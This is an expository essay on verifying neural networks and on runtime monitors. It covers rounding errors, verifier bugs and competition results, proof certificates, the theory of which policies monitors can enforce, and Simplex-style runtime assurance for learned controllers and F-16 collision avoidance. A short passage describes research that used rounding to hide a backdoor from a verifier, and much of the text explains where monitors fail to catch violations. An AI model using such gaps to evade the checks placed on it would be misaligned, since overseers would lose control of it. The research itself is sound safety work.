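The difference is usually tiny, but it matters when a proof has no margin. If g = 0.5 in the running example, a positive x never changes in exact arithmetic, because 1.5x − 0.5x = x. A system that starts at or below a positive limit c therefore never exceeds it. Suppose c is 1 + 2⁻²³, the smallest 32-bit number above 1, and the system starts at x = c. The product 1.5x falls exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it up. Subtracting 0.5x produces another tie that rounds up, so the next state is 1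 + 2 × 2⁻²³, which is over the limit. Many processors can also multiply and subtract in a single operation that rounds only once. If the program uses that operation, x stays at c.

With g = 0.6 this problem disappears, because x shrinks by 10% per step and an error in the seventh digit is too small to offset that.

Two papers from 2021 showed that people can exploit rounding. Jia and Rinard took a trained network and found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. Zombori and colleagues built networks that a complete verifier wrongly certified as robust, and showed that the same trick could hide a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A tiny change to the weights blocked their attack, but they suspected that others were possible.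 The backdoor mainly concerns people who verify networks from suppliers they don't trust, while the inputs that Jia and Rinard found are a problem even if everyone is honest.

### Outward rounding

The classic remedy is *outward rounding*, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact result. This widens the bounds slightly. It also makes graphics processors harder to use, because common machine-learning libraries don't let the user choose the direction of rounding. PyRAT can run on a graphics processor, but in the report by Ladner and colleagues, its developers claim floating-point soundness only for ordinary processors.

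A verifier that uses outward rounding can still produce bounds that the deployed network violates. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász et al., 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain the output that the deployed network actually computes. The paper proves that existing theoretically sound approaches, including interval analysis, are not practically sound.

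For example, suppose the verifier computes the three-number sum by cancelling the two large numbers first. Even with outward rounding, it gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact sum. If the deployed network adds the numbers in the other order, it outputs 0, which is outside the interval.

Szász and colleagues also built networks whose behaviour depends on features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic. Every verifier the team tested gave wrong results for these networks. Because the networks were specially made, the demonstration doesn't show how often verifiers are wrong about ordinary ones, but it refutes any claim that these verifiers cover deployed networks in general.

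A verifier can allow for every order of addition by widening its bounds further. For n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values total 100, that is about 0.006. For the three numbers above, it is about 24, so the verifier can only place the result roughly between −23 and 25. Errors also carry over from layer to layer. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder computationally than theoretical soundness. The wider bounds still depend on the hardware rounding as the standard prescribes. Some graphics processors have a faster mode that shortens numbers before multiplying them, and the bound above doesn't cover it.

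Another option is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the network's mathematical description. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 verification problems written in plain C and uses them to test eight general software verifiers. The problems range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. A software verifier can follow the order of operations that the programmer wrote, but the guarantee then depends on the compiler preserving that order, and it doesn't carry over to a different implementation on a graphics processor.

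### Hidden counterexamples

Bugs can do more damage than rounding, because they can produce false proofs even when the margin is large. They are hard to notice, since a false proof looks the same as a real success on a hard problem until somebody finds a counterexample. In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

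Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, recount this case and offer a test with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs, the planted counterexamples, while resisting attacks everywhere else. They ran stronger attacks and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that these attacks missed. A verifier that returns "safe" for any of the 206 has a bug. They also included instances with no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume that every property is false.

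Three well-known verifiers certified some of the false properties. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified up to 10, depending on how they split the problem, and the 2023 version of Marabou certified 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou certified none, but neither supports the benchmark's transformers, which accounted for 19 of the older Marabou's errors.

Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to average pooling, an operation that slides a small window over an image and averages the values inside it. The code was written for windows that move by exactly their own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different amount. Both verifiers inherited the bug from the library auto_LiRPA, whose developers have since fixed it. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence that a result is correct if they share the code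 that computes the bounds.

The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Six of the thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026 can also use Gurobi.

No verifier certified any of the 137 false properties of plain ReLU networks, the type that developers test most. But a verifier can pass the benchmark by returning "unknown" every time. PyRAT gave no false results, but it found none of the counterexamples.

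ACT, one of the 2026 entrants, uses a check that takes less work and needs no planted counterexamples. It runs networks on sampled inputs and checks that the actual values lie within the bounds it computed. If a value falls outside, the bounds are wrong, whatever the final verdict, but the samples may miss a bug.

### Wrong verdicts in competition

Most competition instances have no known correct answer, so when tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the reported counterexample. If the output violates the property, the tools that answered "safe" were wrong. Otherwise, the tool that reported the counterexample loses points.

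In 2025 this procedure had a new problem because rounding made some of the counterexamples that Kaulen and colleagues checked violate the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one counting a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when run on their own machine, and the other allowing a tolerance of one millionth. For each rule, the table shows how many verdicts on the regular track were wrong or reported a violation without a valid counterexample.

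| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox has by far the most errors, but its author doesn't claim that its "safe" verdicts are sound, since its samples can miss part of the range of outputs.

For the other tools, the second column is hard to interpret. Each tool lost exactly as many accepted proofs as it gained errors, so the tolerance turned accepted proofs into errors. Some of those proofs may be false. Others may be correct proofs of properties that hold by less than a millionth, which the looser rule treats as violated. The choice of rule also determined which of NNV and nnenum ranked fifth and which sixth.

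Kaulen and colleagues called for discussion of how to handle such cases and suggested research into counterexamples that hold on all hardware. They also planned to explore using known answers where they exist. For example, one benchmark translates 100 logic formulas into networks, and its designer knows which 50 have a solution.

Ladner and colleagues describe the compromise adopted for 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with fixed software versions. A counterexample that misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴ still earns full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a tool that answered "safe". The organisers acknowledge that their reference output is itself rounded, so the rule makes borderline decisions reproducible but not necessarily correct for every machine.

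Apart from Agate, which produced faulty counterexamples, NeuralSAT had the most errors in 2026 with 94, followed by nnenum with 58. α,β-CROWN had one. Five tools had none, including Vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI coding agent. A count of zero is encouraging but doesn't rule out false proofs, because the competition can expose one only if somebody produces a valid counterexample or already knows the answer.

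A tool can also prove the wrong statement because it misinterprets the specification. Until recently, the competition's specification language had no precise syntax and no standard parser (the program that reads a specification). Each team wrote its own parser, and these differed subtly in what they accepted. The 2026 edition introduced a version of the language with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. This should reduce misinterpretations, although a bug in a shared parser could affect many tools at once.

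### Proofs that a separate program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "safe" verdict usually comes with no evidence. A *proof-producing verifier* supports that verdict with a certificate that a much smaller program can check. We no longer need to trust the verifier, because if a bug led it to call an unsafe network safe, the checker would reject the certificate.

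Isac and colleagues added this feature to Marabou in 2022. The running example with g = 0.6 shows the principle. Let y be the state that follows x. To show that y can't exceed 1 when x is between 0 and 1, the verifier has to show that three conditions contradict each other:

1. y = 0.9x;
2. x ≤ 1;
3. y > 1.

The certificate is a list of multipliers, here 1, 0.9 and 1. The checker multiplies each condition by its multiplier and adds the results. The second condition becomes 0.9x ≤ 0.9. Adding the first gives y ≤ 0.9, which contradicts the third. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions is contradictory. Finding them may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which the checker can do with exact fractions.

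If the verifier splits unstable units, the certificate becomes a tree that can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units. The checker confirms that every split covers both cases and that every branch ends in a contradiction. On the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, Isac and colleagues found that Marabou could produce certificates in almost all cases with little extra time. Zhou and colleagues point out that this kind of proof production works only for the verifier it was built into. The organisers of VNN-COMP nevertheless hope to eventually require proofs of "safe" verdicts from every tool.

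The checker still has to be correct. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program, so it could have bugs and rounding errors too. Desmartin and colleagues wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it accepts only valid certificates. This proof still relies on Imandra being correct, and the final result also relies on the network and the property being translated correctly into formulas. The certificate also describes a network that computes with exact numbers, so it does not cover rounding errors in the deployed network.

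### Verifiers proved correct

Developers can also prove the whole verifier correct, so that individual verdicts need no certificates. This usually requires a *proof assistant*, a program in which people write formal proofs and a small core checks every step. In 2015, Jourdan and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to do this for Verasco, which analyses C programs by abstract interpretation. Verasco's users still have to trust Coq's core, the formal definition of the C language and the software that turns the verified code into a running program. The main drawback is the amount of work, because every new kind of abstract step needs its own proof.

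Neural networks are hard for proof assistants to handle. Daggitt (2026) warns in a set of slides that just writing down a network may crash a proof assistant, since even networks he considers small have tens of millions of parameters. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has more than 3,500 types of operator. A specification with images as input can contain millions of variables and constraints, more than proof assistants can process efficiently. Proof assistants also don't support deployment to custom hardware. Using an external verifier avoids some of these difficulties, but its result has to be taken on trust unless it comes with a certificate.

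### Automatic checks of new abstract steps

Proving each new abstract step by hand is slow, and new activation functions keep appearing. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, let a language model propose the steps and a solver check them. Their system works in a loop:

1. The language model writes several candidate steps in a small specialised language.
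2. A syntax checker finds malformed code, and a second model tries to repair it.
3. The solver tries to prove that each candidate is sound for every possible abstract state. If it fails, it returns a counterexample.
4. The system scores how far each candidate is from being sound, and gives the best one and its counterexample back to the language model.

The loop ends when the solver proves a candidate sound or the system runs out of attempts.

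Gu and colleagues use the example of HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 below −3 and 1 above 3, with a straight line in between. An obvious upper bound, the line joining the two ends of the graph over the input range, is sound for ReLU but not for HardSigmoid. For inputs between 0 and 4, this line rises from 0.5 to 1. At 3 it reaches only 0.875, while the function is already 1. A few random tests might miss this error, but the solver checks all cases. They chose HardSigmoid because they knew of no published sound step for it in the standard form they used, so the model couldn't just recall one. They report that their system matches hand-written steps for common functions and finds precise new ones for more complicated functions.

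The language model doesn't need to be reliable, because an unsound proposal fails the check. But we do have to trust the solver, the rules that define soundness and the compiler that turns accepted steps into executable code. The specialised language leaves out implementation details, so the check wouldn't catch a rounding error or a bug that the compiler introduces.

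## What a runtime monitor can detect and enforce

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever send a particular message M. But a runtime monitor can keep any program from sending M by comparing each outgoing message with M and stopping the program before a match is sent. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a similar example with the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Deciding in advance whether a program will ever overwrite the boot sector is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor can wait until the program is about to do so and then stop it.

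This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, which concerns what a program would do on all its runs, while the monitor checks only the current run so far. It doesn't determine whether the program would have sent M on another input or at a later time. The program and monitor together never send M, whether the program is harmless or dangerous.

### Safety and liveness

A *run* is the sequence of events that a system produces, which is infinite if the system never stops. A *prefix* of a run is the part of it up to some moment. In this field, a *property* is a condition that each run either satisfies or violates on its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define the two main kinds as follows:

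- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite prefix whose every continuation also violates P;
- P is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies P.

"The program never sends M" is a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo the sending. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because a missing answer could always arrive later. Adding a deadline, as in "every request gets an answer within 5 seconds", makes the requirement a safety property, because once 5 seconds have passed without an answer, nothing that happens later can repair the violation. Many requirements combine the two kinds, such as "the program never opens a private file, and it eventually stops".

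Whether a program leaks a secret isn't a property in this sense. If a program outputs 7, we can't tell whether the 7 reveals anything about a password without knowing what the program would have output with a different password. *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, 2015) therefore describes a leak as a pair of runs that have the same public inputs but different public outputs.

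A monitor that halts runs can even create a leak, because a set of runs can be free of leaks while a subset of it is not (Schneider 2000, *Enforceable Security Policies*). For example, suppose a program prints a random bit that is independent of a secret bit. If a monitor halts every run in which the two would differ, any bit the program still prints equals the secret.

A monitor can get around this by enforcing a stricter safety property, such as "no messages after reading the secret file", but this also blocks harmless messages. The monitors of Ngo and colleagues can instead run extra copies of the program with different inputs. In *secure multi-execution*, for instance, the public outputs come from a copy that never receives the real secret. Ngo and colleagues' method treats the program as a black box, but assumes that the program always responds to an input in finite time.

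### Monitors that can only halt the system

Schneider showed that a monitor whose only response is to halt the system can enforce at most safety properties. His argument starts from the information such a monitor has:

1. It observes one run, so it has to judge each run on its own.
2. It can't rely on what the program will do later. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must halt it, because the program might stop there anyway. An acceptable run therefore can't have an unacceptable prefix.
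3. It has to reject an unacceptable run after finitely many steps.

Any requirement that meets these conditions is a safety property, so no halting monitor can enforce "every request eventually gets an answer".

Schneider models these monitors as *security automata*, which change state as events occur and halt the program if they have no transition for its next event. Two states are enough to forbid sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state that permits everything, and the first file read moves it to the other state. That state has no transition for sending, so an attempt to send ends the program. Several automata can run side by side to enforce all their requirements together.

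Schneider also pointed out that a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. If a program must answer a request within 5 seconds, a monitor can halt it after 4.9 seconds, but the deadline will still pass without an answer. If the limit is 1,000 program steps instead, halting does prevent a violation because a halted program takes no more steps, though the person who made the request still gets no answer.

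In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) made this limit precise by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A halting monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation occurs through an event it can prevent. "No login for 3 time units after a failure" meets this condition because the monitor can refuse logins, even though it can't prevent failures or the passage of time. "Every request leads to a delivery within 3 time units" doesn't meet it, because the violation occurs on a clock tick.

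Whether a monitor could enforce a given policy can be undecidable. Basin and colleagues prove this for policies written as context-free languages, a class that includes most programming-language grammars. For policies that a finite automaton can describe, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, making it one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

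Hamlen and colleagues compare monitors with static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and with *program rewriting*, which modifies a program before it runs. They define a policy as any condition that a program either satisfies or doesn't. All three mechanisms may read the program's text.

Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies, because by definition it must, in finite time, accept every program that satisfies the policy and reject every other program. "Halts within 100 steps" is one such policy, because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time and an analyser can try every possible sequence of them.

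For monitors, Hamlen and colleagues take Schneider's three conditions and add Viswanathan's requirement that an algorithm be able to judge any finite run. Without this requirement, "the program always halts" would count as enforceable, because the monitor's test could be whether the program always halts. That test gives the same verdict at every moment, but no algorithm can carry it out.

The policies that meet all four conditions are exactly the *co-recursively enumerable* (coRE) ones. A policy is coRE if some procedure halts and rejects every program that violates the policy, and runs forever on every program that satisfies it. All decidable policies are coRE, but some coRE policies, such as "never overwrites the boot sector", are undecidable.

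Hamlen and colleagues show that coRE is only an upper bound on the class of policies that monitors can enforce, whereas earlier work had treated it as exactly that class. Their proof constructs a monitor from a coRE policy. The monitor runs the rejecting procedure alongside the program, one step further with each event, and intervenes when the procedure finds a violation. This may happen only after the harm, because the procedure might need a million steps to find a violation that the program commits at its tenth step.

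One example is a service that lends out a resource and can't take it back. A program announces when it has finished with the resource, and the service then lends it to another program. The policy forbids a program from using the resource after announcing that it has finished. A monitor can easily recognise a forbidden use, but by then a second program may already have the resource. To prevent the conflict, the monitor would have to block the false announcement, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will use the resource again.

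The available interventions matter too. A monitor that can only terminate programs can't enforce "the program never terminates", although this policy is coRE.

A program rewriter must finish on every program, and its output must satisfy the policy. If the original program already satisfied the policy, the output must also be equivalent to the original. Which policies rewriting can enforce depends on which programs count as equivalent. If an algorithm can decide equivalence, rewriting can't enforce any policy on individual runs that static analysis couldn't. For more realistic notions of equivalence, Hamlen and colleagues prove that rewriting can enforce some policies that aren't coRE and can't enforce others. The class of policies it can enforce may not match any class in the arithmetic hierarchy, the standard ranking of undecidable problems.

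Rewriting can enforce the policy that a program must behave exactly as if a certain secret file didn't exist, but monitors can't. Checking this policy would mean comparing the program's behaviour with and without the file, which isn't even coRE. But a rewriter can alter the program so that every directory listing it receives leaves the file out. The rewriter doesn't need to determine whether the program would have reacted to the file, because the change prevents any reaction and doesn't affect the behaviour of programs that would have ignored it.

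No rewriter can enforce "halts on at least one input" if two programs count as equivalent when they halt on the same inputs. Suppose a rewriter R could. For any program A, we could write a program A′ that takes a number i and an input s, runs A on s for i steps, stops if A has stopped by then, and otherwise loops forever. The rewritten program R(A′) must halt on some input, and by trying all inputs for longer and longer we would eventually find one. Call it (i, s), and run A on s for i steps:

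- If A stops, it halts on at least one input.
- If A doesn't stop, A′ loops on an input where R(A′) halts. The two aren't equivalent, so A′ violated the policy, which means that A halts on no input at all.

R would therefore let us decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts on any input, which is impossible.

The table shows how Hamlen and colleagues classify these examples.

| Policy | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriting |
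|---|---|---|---|
| Halts within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never overwrites the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behaves as if the secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| Halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

They conclude that a monitor can actually enforce only the policies that are both coRE and enforceable by rewriting. The supporting theorem applies to notions of equivalence that allow for the extra steps a monitor's checks add. For a policy in both classes, a monitor can catch every bad event before it happens without interfering with any program that satisfies the policy. This holds for any test of runs that defines the policy, provided the test gives the same result for equivalent runs and rejects every run that has a rejected prefix.

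### Monitors that edit the run

Many real monitors do more than halt a program. Ligatti and colleagues model them as *edit automata*, which can suppress an action or insert one. The edited run must always satisfy the property being enforced, and the monitor must not change a run that already satisfies it.

An edit automaton can withhold a program's actions until the run so far is acceptable and then release them all together. If the run never becomes acceptable, the automaton never releases them. Databases similarly make changes permanent only when the whole transaction is complete.

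This technique works for every *renewal property*, provided that the empty run is acceptable and an algorithm can decide whether a finite run is acceptable. In a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness. Edit automata can enforce non-renewal properties only when a single acceptable continuation remains and the monitor can compute it.

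Edit automata can enforce the liveness property that a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record. The monitor withholds all of the program's actions until the program writes the record. It can't make the program write one, but if the program never does, none of its actions take effect, and a run with no actions satisfies the property.

"Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a renewal property if requests can overlap. If a new request always arrives before the program has answered the previous one, every request may get an answer even though at least one is always waiting. A monitor that withholds actions until no request is waiting would then block a valid run forever. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about programs that open and close resources.

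Withholding an action works only if the program can carry on as though the action had happened. A monitor can't, for example, wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. Ngo and colleagues observe that holding back an output often stops an interactive program altogether, because its next input is a response to that output.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) sorts actions into four kinds by how a monitor can control them. The monitor can both insert and suppress some actions, such as opening a file. It can insert but not suppress others, such as a delay. It can suppress but not insert a third kind, such as sending an email, which it can block but not write on the program's behalf. It can only observe the rest. Whether a monitor can enforce a property depends on which kinds of action the property involves.

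### Three verdicts

A monitor that only detects violations has to report something about a run that isn't over. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts:

- "satisfied" if every continuation of the run so far satisfies the property;
- "violated" if every continuation violates it;
- "not yet known" otherwise.

The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are permanent. For "the program never sends M", the verdict may change from "not yet known" to "violated", but it can't become "satisfied" while the program could still send M. For "the program eventually sends M", the verdict can only change to "satisfied".

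A runtime monitor can never determine whether a system meets the requirement "every request eventually gets an answer". After any finite run, all outstanding answers could still arrive, or a new request could go unanswered forever. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) gives this kind of requirement as an example where a monitor can only output "not yet known". If each answer must arrive within 5 seconds, a monitor can report a violation.

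The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) call a prefix *ugly* if no continuation of it can produce a definite verdict. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes strongly monitorable properties, where every prefix can still lead to a definite verdict, from weakly monitorable ones, where at least one prefix produces a verdict. For example, "the run begins with a self-test, and every request eventually gets an answer" is only weakly monitorable. The monitor reports a violation at once if the first event is not a self-test, but it can never reach a verdict if the first event is a self-test.

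Strong monitorability makes a verdict possible but doesn't guarantee one, as *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) emphasises. "The program eventually sends M" is strongly monitorable because the program could send M at any time, but if it never does, the monitor never reaches a verdict. "The program never sends M, and every request eventually gets an answer" is also strongly monitorable, although a monitor can detect violations only of the first half.

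Undecidability also limits how early a monitor can give its verdict. A monitor that always reported as soon as the outcome was certain would have to report "satisfied" before the first event if every possible run satisfied the property. For several expressive languages for timing requirements, no algorithm can decide whether every possible run satisfies a given property. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* therefore studies monitors whose definite verdicts are always correct but may come later than necessary.

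More detailed verdicts can make "not yet known" more useful. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (2007), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split this verdict into "possibly violated" and "possibly satisfied". A monitor could report "possibly violated" while a request is waiting and "possibly satisfied" when none is, and it may switch between them any number of times. *Time for Timed Monitorability* adds the minimum time until a definite verdict is possible. When a request with a 5-second limit arrives and no other request is waiting, the monitor could report that no violation can occur for another 5 seconds.

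### Conditions for enforcement in practice

A monitor can enforce a property only if it receives every relevant event. The automaton that forbids sending after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The program must also be unable to change the monitor's code or memory.

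Observing more events can take more time. If the property depends on every detail of the program's state, the monitor has to act at each machine instruction, which can be very slow. Monitoring file access is much faster, because a program already has to call the operating system each time it opens a file.

The monitor must also act before an event takes effect, so it must predict at least one step ahead. In the unsafe version of the running example (g = 0.4), once x reaches about 1.95, the controller's next correction of 0.78 would take it over the limit of 2. A monitor can block that correction if it first calculates the next state, whereas waiting until x exceeds 2 would only let it detect the violation.

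Blocking the controller's correction is useful only if the monitor can substitute a safe action. With no correction, the next state would be 2.92, which is worse than the state the controller's correction would have produced. The monitor must supply a correction of about 0.93 or more, with equipment strong enough to deliver it. Stopping is often safe for a program that sends messages but may not be for a moving machine, so monitors of physical systems often rely on a fallback controller.

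### What a silent monitor certifies

If a correct monitor for a safety property has received every relevant event and reported nothing, the run so far contains no violation that the monitor could have recognised by now. This alone doesn't guarantee that the rest of the run will be safe. In the running example, a monitor that checks whether x exceeds 2 reports nothing for the first seven steps whether g is 0.4 or 0.6, although only the version with g = 0.6 is safe. A monitor for "every request eventually gets an answer" can never report a violation, so the absence of a report gives no information about whether that property holds.

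If a monitor detects no violations over many runs, that can be statistical evidence that violations will be rare in future runs, provided they resemble the past ones. If 1,000 independent runs under the same conditions contain no violation, the violation rate per run is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This estimate no longer applies if the inputs change, somebody retrains a component, or an attacker starts choosing the inputs.

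A monitor that enforces a property can support a guarantee about the future. The guarantee depends on showing that the monitor receives every relevant event, acts in time and always has a safe action available. If those conditions hold, years without an alarm don't make the guarantee any stronger.

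## Runtime monitors around learned components

A learned controller can run under a monitor that switches to a *fallback controller* when the next command would be dangerous. The fallback controller is simple enough to verify separately. Lui Sha pioneered this arrangement as the *Simplex architecture*, and engineers also call it *runtime assurance*. It suits learned components because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so developers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof.

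### Recoverable states

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that can remain acceptable. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but nothing can stop it in time. The *recoverable set* contains only the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. For a car that can brake at a metres per second squared and is d metres from a wall, these are the states where the speed v satisfies

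v² ≤ 2ad.

With a = 8, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs at least 56 metres.

At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's command would produce. If that state is in the recoverable set, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts. A system that starts in the recoverable set never leaves it, whatever the learned controller does, so the set is an inductive invariant of the combined system.

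For the car, engineers can describe the recoverable set with a formula in advance. This is difficult for a complicated machine, and the formula often covers only part of the set, which makes the monitor intervene earlier than necessary. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback controller from the predicted state at every step. The simulation can cover only a limited time, so it has to end in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give as examples a vehicle at rest, an aircraft flying in circles and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. They warn that the predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer, and that a simulation that computes positions only at intervals can miss a violation between those positions.

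They also don't regard runtime assurance as a substitute for a reasonably good primary controller, as the running example shows.

### The running example with a limited fallback

In the unsafe version of the running example (g = 0.4), a positive x grows by 10% per step. Suppose the fallback controller always applies the strongest correction its equipment allows, u = 0.8. The next state is then 1.5x − 0.8, which is at most x exactly when x is at most 1.6. The recoverable set is therefore all x up to 1.6, even though the system counts as unsafe only above 2.

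The table shows what happens from x = 1 with two different settings of the monitor.

| | Monitor switches if the next state would exceed 2 | Monitor switches if the next state would exceed 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| State when the monitor switches | 1.949 | 1.464 |
| Next state under the learned controller | 2.144 | 1.611 |
| Next state under the fallback controller | 2.123 | 1.396 |

With the limit at 2, the monitor correctly predicts the violation and switches to the fallback before it happens, but the fallback is too weak to prevent it. If the state starts slightly outside the recoverable set, the system still violates the limit, but more slowly. From x = 1.61, the fallback takes the system to 1.615, then 1.6225, and past 2 at the tenth step.

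With the limit at 1.6, the system is safe forever. For any x up to 1.6, either the learned controller's next state is also at most 1.6, or the fallback produces 1.5x − 0.8, which is at most 1.6. This argument uses no information about the network, so it holds for every value of g. But it requires a proof about the fallback, because the safety limit and the learned controller alone don't determine the figure of 1.6.

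The monitor must also allow for measurement errors. If the sensor can read x up to 0.05 too low, the true next state can be 0.075 higher than the prediction, so the monitor should switch when the prediction exceeds 1.525.

The system's behavior also depends on when the monitor hands control back. If the fallback keeps control after the first switch, x becomes negative on its seventh step and then moves away from 0 faster and faster. The system is still formally safe, because the specification forbids only values above 2. If the monitor instead returns control as soon as the learned controller's command is acceptable, x stays between about 1.38 and 1.6 forever, and the fallback has to act repeatedly. The machine is safe but never returns to its proper position, which would take a better learned controller.

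Some monitors make the smallest change to a command that keeps the next state in the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues call these *active set invariance filters*. At x = 1.464, the learned controller's correction is 0.586, and the monitor only needs to raise it to 0.596. The next state is then exactly 1.6, where only the full correction of 0.8 keeps the state in the set, so making the smallest change leaves little margin for errors in the model.

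### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, where it monitors a human pilot instead of a learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, though the pilot can override it.

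The recoverable set depends on speed and dive angle. At 400 knots, a 5 g pull-up follows a curve with a radius of about a kilometre, so an aircraft pulling out of a 60-degree dive loses roughly 500 metres of height, plus whatever it loses while rolling level. At twice the speed, it loses four times as much height in the pull-up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In two similar cases over Nevada, Popular Science reports, the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the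 recovery.

Before Auto GCAS existed, the US Air Force lost 34 F-16s in ground collisions between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to a flight-test engineer quoted by DefenceTalk. Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this type. Both organisations helped to develop it, and their counts of rescues don't show how often it fails. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, and the US Navy plans to put it on two types of carrier aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

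### Monitors that depend on perception

Auto GCAS can look up the terrain on a map. A car has no map of the objects that might be on the road, so its monitor has to detect them with sensors. If the monitor used the same neural network as the driving software, both would miss the same obstacles.

*Perception Simplex* avoids this by giving the monitor its own obstacle detector, a geometric algorithm that uses laser distance measurements. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. With k = 0.01 and b = 0.2, for example, it would detect anything at least 0.7 metres high from 50 metres away. By the braking formula, a car that decelerates at a = 8 m/s² could then drive at up to 28 metres per second and still stop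 in time, ignoring reaction time, but it would have to drive more slowly to be sure of stopping for lower obstacles.

The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles, or ones moving away, and it assumes that the sensors and brakes work. The fallback can only stop the car, so it brakes for obstacles the car would never have hit. Bansal and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the monitor use the learned system's lane detection. The monitor then brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.

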